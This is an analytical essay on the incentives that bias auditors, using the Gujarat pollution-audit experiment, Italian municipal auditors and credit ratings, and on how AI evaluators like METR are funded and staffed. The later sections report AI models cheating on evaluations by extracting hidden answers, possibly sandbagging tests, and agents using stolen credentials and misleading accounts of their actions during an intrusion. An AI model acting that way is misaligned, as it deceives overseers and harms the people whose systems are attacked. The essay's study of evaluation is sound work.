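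Enron held all three powers over its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002), "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." Enron was also paying Andersen $27 million for consulting work. According to internal documents described by Fox News (2015), Andersen's staff met in February 2001 to discuss Enron and the conflicts of interest of its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who was also earning money from a partnership connected with the company. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged that Andersen could manage the risks, and kept the client, which collapsed later that year.

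Antle thought in January 2002 that there was too little information to say whether the fees had bought Andersen's silence. The trade magazine CFO reported that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, had dismissed the idea on television. A single scandal can't settle the question, because nobody knows what Andersen would have reported if someone else had chosen and paid it. To find out, researchers would have to assign similar auditors to different arrangements and check their reports against the truth.

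### The experiment in Gujarat

Four economists did this in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

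Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The rest carried on as before. For the plants they picked, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
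- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" came unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

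Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney, but the colleges found 59% of them over it. Auditors had also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Someone inventing a figure has good reason to choose one in that band, because it meets the limit without looking suspiciously low.

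Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied, compared with about 5% under the new system. Better auditors do not explain the difference, because 15 of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at plants that were not its clients. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

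Plants under the new system also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). The fall came from the dirtiest plants, because only they had much to fear from an honest report, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases where it found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300.

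### Which change made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, pooled payment and back-checks together, so their experiment can't show how much each change contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If a pool pays the fee but the plant still picks the auditor, the plant can choose a lenient one. If the fee is too low, even an assigned auditor can't afford to take the measurements. Without back-checks, the auditor might simply pocket the higher pay.

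Accuracy pay came a year later, and reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. This suggests that accuracy pay had a separate effect, though there was no randomised comparison to confirm it. The plants lost the powers to pay, choose and rehire their auditors at the same time, so the Gujarat evidence cannot be used to rank the importance of those powers.

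A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of letting the audited body choose and rehire its auditor, because it changed appointments rather than fees. Italian mayors used to choose the professional auditors who review their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's three-year term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns still waiting to switch. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns' net surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, largely because they collected more property tax. The improvement was greater where the last auditor chosen by the mayor was in a first term and could still hope for a second, which suggests that the power to rehire was part of the problem.

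*Auditors conflict of interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020) studied the same reform and found that towns' reported finances got worse, which it interprets as a sign of more truthful accounts. The other Italian study also counts the reform a success, but because the reported figures improved. Auditors chosen by lot may have made mayors more careful, more honest, or both. But neither study had an independent check like the one the engineering colleges provided, so it is hard to tell better conduct from better reporting. Together, the two studies support taking the choice of auditor away from the client, but less firmly than either does alone.

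### When borrowers pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. American rating agencies once charged the investors who used the ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

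Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P when only Moody's charged issuers, and that S&P's ratings rose to match once it began charging them too. The average rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category. It occurred only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees caused it.

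Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and finds that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones. It suggests that this is because a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information. Similarly, an AI evaluator on good terms with a developer may learn more, and it could lose some of that information if a reform put the two at arm's length.

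More recent evidence also makes it hard to attribute lenient or inaccurate ratings to the payer alone. Qin and Zhou (2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Switching the payer from one interested party to another also replaces one conflict of interest with another. Investors have their own preferences, which are likely to bias the ratings they pay for, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018).

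An auditor's distance from the client may matter more than who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied one rating agency's ratings of securities built from pooled debts. Issuers paid for the work of both the agency's ratings team and its internal surveillance team, but the surveillance team judged the securities more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side.

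Congress has considered taking the choice away from issuers. A provision in the U.S. Code (2010) requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to set up a system that assigns agencies to rate such products, so that issuers cannot pick their own. The provision left the SEC to decide what was "necessary or appropriate". The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (December 2012) compared assignment with two milder options and, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, recommended a roundtable as the next step. In Italy, large cities regained the right to appoint the heads of their own audit committees in 2019.

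### Whether reputation is enough

Defenders of client-paid auditing reply that an auditor's opinion is worth buying only if people believe it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* makes this argument for rating agencies, whose business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee could be worth the risk of losing it. Some evidence supports this view. The study of going-concern reports described earlier found that American auditors were stricter with their larger clients, and even in Gujarat's corrupt market, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Andersen's case shows how severe the penalty for losing that reputation can be. The firm gave up its licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction over its handling of Enron's audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but according to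 The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*, the damage to the firm's reputation has kept it from returning as a viable business.

Andersen, though, had as much reputation to lose as almost any firm in the world, and it still kept Enron as a client. The prospect of ruin deters people only if they think ruin is likely, and Andersen's staff had concluded that the risks were manageable.

The value of a reputation also depends on who chooses the auditor. A good name among investors and regulators is little help to an auditor whose customers want leniency. In Gujarat, the plants hired their own auditors, so an audit firm had reason to become known for lenient reports. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, where each has more to lose, but they add that recent American history gives little reason to rely on it without a regulator. Governments and the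 public want accurate reports from AI evaluators, but the developer usually decides who writes the next one.

### A worked example

The inequality from earlier, under which softening a finding pays when B > d × L, shows how the possible remedies differ. The figures here are invented. Suppose an evaluator hopes for future work from a developer worth $2 million. The developer will renew the contract with a probability of 0.9 after a mild report and 0.5 after a harsh one. The benefit of softening is then the part of the future work that depends on the report:

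B = (0.9 − 0.5) × $2 million = $0.8 million

If the chance of exposure, d, is 0.1 and the loss from exposure, L, is $5 million, the expected loss is $0.5 million and softening is profitable.

| Arrangement | B | d × L | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays and chooses | $0.8m | $0.5m | Yes |
| Pooled fund pays, developer still chooses | $0.8m | $0.5m | Yes |
| Random assignment | $0 | $0.5m | No |
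| Developer pays and chooses, back-checks raise d to 0.2 | $0.8m | $1.0m | No |

A pooled fund, which collects money from several developers and pays evaluators through a third party, has no effect here by itself, because the developer can still drop an evaluator that displeases it. Random assignment reduces B to zero because the report no longer affects who gets the next contract, though the evaluator's staff may still hope for jobs at the developer. Back-checks make softening a report riskier but don't remove the incentive to do it, so they are more fragile than random assignment. If the future work were worth $3 million, B would rise to $1.2 million and softening would pay again.

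### From factories to AI developers

Duflo and colleagues believe the conflict of interest they studied exists wherever outside auditors work for the firms they audit, though they caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. The basic lesson does seem to apply to AI. A developer that chooses its evaluator can reward mild reports however the evaluator is paid, so changing who pays without changing who chooses will probably fall short.

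But random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and there may be only two or three evaluators skilled enough to assess a specialised subject such as biological weapons. A draw among so few is easy to predict, and developers who disliked one evaluator could jointly push to have it removed from the list. Adding weaker evaluators would not solve the problem, since the Italian reform did more good where the auditors had more expertise, according to a later version of Vannutelli's abstract.

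Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need this kind of initial learning. A non-renewable term of, say, three years would give an AI evaluator time to learn without giving it a reason to soften its findings to keep the contract.

Back-checks would be harder to interpret for AI evaluations than for pollution audits. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, and the law sets a limit on emissions. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, and two honest teams may reach different conclusions about the same model because one wrote better prompts, gave the model better tools or spent longer on the work. A discrepancy would therefore be little evidence that either team was dishonest. Paying evaluators for accuracy, as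 judged by back-checks, could even do harm, since they might earn more by guessing what the second team would say than by reporting what they found.

A second team could do a narrower back-check by rerunning the first team's tests on a stored copy of the same model and comparing the results with the published report. This would expose invented results and the omission of bad ones, which is roughly what the colleges found in Gujarat. It would not reveal that the first team had chosen an easy test.

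Even an honest report may change little if a bad result is unlikely to bring a penalty. In Gujarat, plants only slightly over the legal pollution limit were unlikely to be penalized by the regulator, and they showed no sign of cutting their pollution when their auditors began reporting truthfully. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a bad evaluation similarly has little reason to act on it.

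## How AI evaluators are funded

AI evaluators have no standard source of income. Some charge the developers they test, as audit firms in Gujarat charged factories, while others rely on donations, investors' money or public budgets. Anthropic pays Accenture directly to place staff inside the company. According to CNBC (2026), when Anthropic announced the deal in September 2026, it said there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

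### Tracing the money behind system cards

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, describing the model and how it was tested. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to an evaluator and its funders. If a card cites a METR test, for example, the study links the test to METR and to the foundations that METR names as donors.

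The study mapped 519 evaluations. Developers ran 68% of them internally, which leaves about 166 run by others. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some are paid by developers they help evaluate. The outside evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

Some evaluators would share a funder by chance, so the study compared the actual concentration of funding with what chance would produce. For example, if ten evaluators each drew one funder at random from a list of ten, two or three funders would probably be drawn more than once, but the chance of at least one funder being drawn five or more times is under 2%. The actual funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

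However, donors can't be expected to choose at random. Few foundations are interested in testing AI, and those few would appear often even if they never influenced a report. The 68% figure also gives a short quiz and a long investigation equal weight, and it covers only evaluations that developers chose to cite. As the study acknowledges, the map can show only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. If some evaluators have not disclosed funding from a developer, more of them depend on developers than the map shows.

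### Donations

METR's income has grown very quickly. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported in its tax filing for all of 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. But even over three years, the new commitments would bring in nearly $24 million a year.

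METR announced its first large institutional grant in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR now lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its donors, along with several funds that pool philanthropic money. UK AISI, itself an evaluator, also contributes. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, in July 2026.

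Other non-profits have had less success raising money. Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose or keep control of AI systems, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. At that rate of spending, the remainder would last a little over two years. A single year's revenue can mislead, because American non-profits often record a multi-year grant in the year it is promised. Still, an evaluator in this position has to plan its research around the next grant and has few donors to approach.

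### Fees, investors and public budgets

Vals AI, a company started in 2024, charges model developers to test their models on practical tasks in fields such as law, finance and software development. CNBC reports that it announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, according to Inc. Russia. Vals's revenue was eight times that of 2025.

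Rayan Krishnan, the chief executive of Vals, compares a developer to a student who pays the College Board to sit the SAT, an entrance exam for American universities. The College Board has so many customers that losing one student's fee wouldn't matter, so students can't use their fees to influence the marking. But only a few companies train frontier models. If five developers each supplied a fifth of an evaluator's income, the evaluator might have to dismiss staff if it lost one of them.

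Vals has some protection against the influence of fees, because businesses use its results to choose which model to buy and would stop if the results proved unreliable. It also keeps its questions secret so developers can't train their models on the answers. This makes the scores more accurate but doesn't reduce the influence of the fees.

Venture capital can, for a while, relieve the pressure on an evaluator to please its customers, since it pays salaries before they do. But investors expect a return, and if most revenue comes from AI developers, investors will want to keep those developers happy. A venture fund may also own shares in an AI developer, in which case it profits from that developer's good results as well as from the evaluator's growth.

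Governments fund their own institutes from taxes. In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. An authorisation permits spending but does not provide the money, so Congress would still have to vote for the funds.

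### Whether declining fees is enough

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence is "not just a matter of not getting paid". METR doesn't charge developers, but it uses their computing power for free, which still ties it to them.

Developers supply this computing as free tokens, the small units of text they use to measure and charge for model use. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has said that METR is "definitely not immune" to conflicting incentives, and she listed this free access among them. Several companies give METR access for research even when it isn't evaluating a particular model.

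If a developer stopped giving METR free tokens, METR could use donations to buy them at the ordinary price, but it couldn't buy early access to an unreleased model, because unreleased models are not for sale. Better funding can therefore reduce the part of B in the inequality B > d × L that comes from free computing, but not the part that comes from access. Free tokens are the smaller problem, and an evaluator with $71 million in commitments could remove it by paying for its own tokens, or a pooled fund could pay for every evaluator's.

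Donors may have a financial stake in the companies being evaluated. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now says that it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. This is a substantial tightening, since employees often hold shares in their employer. But the rule's wording covers only employees, and a retired founder or early investor can hold far more shares than any engineer. An evaluator could close this gap by asking its large donors to declare their holdings and publishing the answers.

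Evaluators may own shares too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI and builds tests for it, says on its *Support us* page that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. The sums at stake in any one report are probably trivial. If a company made up 2% of a portfolio and a bad test result cut its share price by 5%, the portfolio would lose 0.1%. The shares are therefore unlikely to reduce independence in fact, but they might reduce independence in appearance, and switching to a fund that leaves out AI companies would cost little.

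Dependence on a few foundations is harder to fix. A foundation can shape the field by choosing which subjects to fund, so it rarely needs to interfere with a report. If the main donors care most about catastrophic risks, evaluators will build tests for those and have less money to study other problems, such as how a hiring system treats older applicants. Shared donors also make agreement between evaluators less informative. A minister who hears the same warning from three non-profits may treat it as three independent opinions, even if one foundation chose to fund all three partly because it shared their outlook.

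### FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test itself, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematical problems for measuring AI models. Such problems are expensive to produce, and Epoch AI approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 questions and owns them. It can see the questions and their solutions, except for 50 questions that Epoch AI holds back.

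A developer with that access could train a model on the answers. Less blatantly, it could test several draft versions of a model on the questions and release the one that happened to score best. Either would raise the score by more than the model's mathematical ability had improved. The arrangement can cause trouble even if OpenAI did neither, because anyone who compares its score with Google's knows that only OpenAI owns the questions.

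The 50 withheld questions offer a partial check. Suppose that a model solves half of the 250 questions OpenAI can see. If it gained nothing from OpenAI's access, it should also solve about half of the other 50, provided that they are equally hard. But luck matters a good deal with so few questions. The standard error of the difference between the two scores, a measure of how far it would typically stray from zero by chance, is

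√(0.5 × 0.5 / 250 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.077

or 7.7 percentage points. By the usual statistical standard, only a gap of about 15 points would be convincing evidence that access had helped. The check would expose a model that had memorised the answers, but it would probably miss one that had gained five points from a favourable choice of version. Withholding more questions would make it sharper.

The arrangement also matters to the mathematicians who write the questions. Some might contribute a problem to a public benchmark but refuse to write one that a single developer will own, so they need to know the terms before they begin. Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. This disclosure lets contributors decide whether to take part and helps readers see which scores to treat with care. It does not make the test equally fair to every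 developer, which would require giving all of them the same access or giving none of them access.

### Who collects, who allocates and who selects

Most reform proposals would stop developers from paying their own evaluators. They differ on who collects the money, who divides it, and who chooses each developer's evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary pool. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls for a compulsory pool to pay evaluators licensed by a public authority or a standalone body. The main alternatives to a pool are taxation and insurance.

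| Source of money | Who collects it | Who allocates it | Who selects the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pool of developers' money (Koivula and Tlaie) | An independent non-profit | The non-profit | The non-profit |
| Levy on developers by law (Kalkar and colleagues) | A fund administrator | The administrator, within a budget that a public body approves | The administrator, under the eye of an independent committee |
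| Taxation (draft Great American AI Act) | The government | Congress | Nobody: a government institute does the testing |
| Insurance premiums | Insurers | Insurers | The insurer or the developer, depending on the policy |

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so that the fund grows with the industry. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for a top company, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. Five such companies would raise $50 million to $250 million, compared with METR's $71 million in commitments. But a developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company may have little capital spending of its own, so it would contribute less than a rival that built the same capacity. Counting rent as well would fix this.

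Under the more complex levy that Kalkar and colleagues describe, a law would require companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much work their models require. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically sound plans. If several evaluators qualified, it could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement.

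The same scheme would pay evaluators when they reach agreed milestones, such as delivering their evidence. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, because a bonus for failures would tempt them to exaggerate. The administrator would not see the findings. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and investigations of incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work.

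Kalkar and colleagues cite two American precedents for the levy. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies, is funded by fees that those companies must pay by law, and drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. These precedents show that a government can make an industry pay for its own oversight, but not that a fund can assign private evaluators well, because companies still choose the auditors whom the PCAOB oversees, and the FDA reviews drugs itself. The Gujarat experiment is a closer precedent for assignment, though its subject was much simpler.

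Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can order a firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the regulator may choose the reviewer. This arrangement needs no standing fund, so a government could adopt it for AI sooner than a levy. It would suit investigations after something has gone wrong better than routine testing, because someone must first decide that a review is necessary.

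Insurers have a financial interest in strict inspections because they pay for accidents that inspectors fail to prevent. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the inspection organisations known as TÜV. Similarly, an insurer that offered AI developers lower premiums for passing a credible evaluation would lose money if the evaluation were lenient.

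This incentive weakens for the largest harms. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion and an AI system causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $49 billion. AI risk is also hard to insure because a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, whereas a boiler explosion destroys one brewery. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks differ from ordinary industrial ones in this respect, and want liability laws that make developers responsible for harm. Without such laws, developers would have little reason to buy the insurance.

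### Objections to a common fund

Developers who no longer pay evaluators individually could still influence them through the fund. This risk is greatest when contributions are voluntary, because a company that dislikes a report can threaten to leave. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. That might get the fund started quickly, but it would let the companies shape its rules. Even a large, irrevocable contribution can leave a body dependent on its funder. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, to cover six years, but the Board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

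Any single fund also concentrates power, whoever controls it. At present, an evaluator that loses one donor can approach another. If nearly all the money passed through one administrator, an evaluator that lost the administrator's support might have to close, even if the administrator's reasons were poor. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside grants for new entrants and allow appeals, which would help. Keeping some philanthropic money outside the fund would help more, because an evaluator that the fund rejected could keep working and show that the rejection was a mistake.

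Compulsory funds and public budgets give politicians influence instead. A government that dislikes an evaluator's findings can cut its budget. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the levy's budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, so their scheme would reduce dependence on developers partly by increasing dependence on the state. A law that fixed the levy's formula for several years would leave less room for annual pressure. Another option is to combine public and industry money. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is funded by both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and separate committees that are independent of the sponsors oversee and review its research. An evaluator that received half its income from each side could survive if either withdrew, though with difficulty.

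Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, a company would pay 50 cents for every $1,000 of capital spending on AI. Smaller companies could find a levy burdensome, especially since Kalkar and colleagues would eventually extend it to businesses that only use AI tools. The levy would need a sliding scale to spare smaller companies.

Delay may be a bigger problem than the fee. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite. That is roughly 43 working days. If a sound evaluation takes at least 20 working days, as AEF-1 suggests, about 23 remain for a fund to invite bids, compare plans, check for conflicts, hear the developer's objections and arrange access. A fund that started this process afresh for every model would often finish after the release. Multi-year assignments,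 which also give an evaluator time to learn a developer's systems, would solve this problem if the fund agreed the price in advance, because testing could then start as soon as a model was ready.

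## Technical staff and the ability to check a developer's claims

An evaluator that cannot design, run and interpret its own tests has to rely on the developer's account, even if it has a secure income, honest staff and no ties to the developer. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 40 of 1,000 test runs, and the developer's engineers say that a fault in the testing software caused 35 of those failures. To find out whether this is true, the evaluator's staff need to be able to read the software and rerun the test. Otherwise, they must accept the engineers' explanation or dispute it without evidence.

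For this reason, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats freedom from undue influence as only one of three conditions for independent evaluation. The evaluator must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

### Work that needs scarce skill

Many programmers could run a published set of questions on a model, but finding out what the model can do is harder. A model that fails a hacking task at first may succeed once a researcher gives it better tools, more time and a chance to retry the steps it got wrong. Researchers call this work elicitation, and an evaluator that does it badly will report a model as safer than it is.

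Scores can also be too high. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it, and found that the model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests, for example by extracting hidden source code to find the right answers. This account comes from 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Business Insider's interviews with METR staff. An evaluator that recorded only the final score would have credited the model with skills it had not shown.

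Building the tests takes skill and a lot of time. To estimate the longest task a model can complete, measured in human working time, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated the model's limit at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Harder tasks would narrow that range, but someone has to write them and time skilled people doing them. Timing five programmers on a single 40-hour task would take 200 hours of expert work.

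After an incident, evaluators may need to study how the developer trained the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run classifiers over the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred during training. For more thorough work, they would remove parts of the data and observe how the model's behaviour changed. Investigators would need to know what ordinary training looks like to make much sense of the results.

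Perhaps the hardest judgement is whether a model behaves differently under test. Barnes of METR told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a model might recognise one of METR's tests, reason that OpenAI would not want it to appear dangerous, and deliberately do a mediocre job. She did not think this very likely, but she was concerned that the test would give the same result for a weak model as for a dangerous one hiding its ability. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look beyond the score, for instance by reading the model's reasoning or training it further to see whether its performance jumps.

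### Pay, vacancies and the shortage of people

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes told Business Insider METR was short of talent rather than money. At the time, METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. METR's advertisement for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000, and its August 2026 advertisement for *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* offers $402,048 to $578,583. *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000, with the possibility of much more for exceptional candidates. An older METR vacancy offered $158,000 to $276,000.

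METR has grown steadily but slowly. It had about 20 people when it advertised for its first dedicated recruiter, in METR's *Technical Recruiter*, and about 30 in the spring of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

METR describes its base salaries on its *Careers* page as "competitive with top AI labs", so its advertisements also give a rough idea of the salaries developers pay. But developers also offer shares, and Chris Painter, METR's president, acknowledges that METR's pay is close to the companies' but comes without equity. A researcher who receives $450,000 in salary and $450,000 in shares each year at a developer would lose half her income by moving to METR for the same salary. METR could offer her $900,000 in cash, but it could not offer shares in a frontier developer without creating a conflict of interest.

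METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) is more positive about hiring, citing "strong interest from candidates" and excellent new researchers from top PhD programmes. The two accounts are compatible if METR can find talented beginners but not enough people with years of experience. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, told Business Insider that the staff shortage already limits how many questions the group can study, particularly about how models reason internally.

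Money could become the limit again if METR grew many times larger, as Barnes would like. The $71 million that donors have committed would pay about 47 people $500,000 a year for three years, with nothing left for rent or computing.

Government institutes compete for the same people, but ordinary civil-service pay scales are far below these figures. A government can exempt an institute from its pay scales, and probably should if it wants staff who can challenge a developer's engineers. But METR already pays what such an exemption would allow and still has trouble hiring. In the short run, a government that raised its offers might mainly draw people away from METR and other non-profits, which would not reduce the overall shortage.

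Painter thinks that clear regulation would persuade more company employees to move, and that the field could then grow very quickly. He has an interest in saying so, since regulation would create demand for METR's services. Still, more people would probably train for a profession, or leave a well-paid job for it, if they expected it to exist in ten years. An exemption from pay scales would do more good at an institute with a lasting legal mandate than at one whose future depends on the next budget.

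### Six days at OpenAI

The small expert team that investigated the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 had more evidence than it could review in the time available. OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how its AI agents behaved during the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the working conditions in unusual detail.

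Three people did the work on OpenAI's premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days to clear these up. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, so they returned for another two days and received a much fuller set.

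For the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Less skilled investigators might have based their conclusions on the company's initial selection. OpenAI also deserves some credit, since it could have declined to provide more.

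METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers as well. OpenAI let METR describe the scope and terms of the work but could redact any other non-public information. It also limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while METR's private report to the company contained over a hundred.

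METR admits that its relationship with OpenAI affected the drafting. In response to OpenAI's comments, METR made corrections and also changed emphasis and tone. The team worried that a harsh process would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. METR says it still stands by its substantive conclusions. Its candour helps readers judge the result, but they cannot see how METR would have worded it without these concerns.

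Reading all the evidence was impossible. There were 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged 2 million tokens, they contained 2.6 billion in total. A person reading 20,000 tokens an hour, roughly a normal speed, would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years. Three people working ten-hour days for six days could have read fewer than two transcripts in full.

They therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and analysis of the transcripts and pick out passages for the humans to inspect. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, in which the team found several errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an episode in which an agent had used stolen credentials and a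 misleading description of its actions, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked another agent to review the episode, that agent suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". In a post that Mother Jones quotes, he wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR expects other errors remain. It believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

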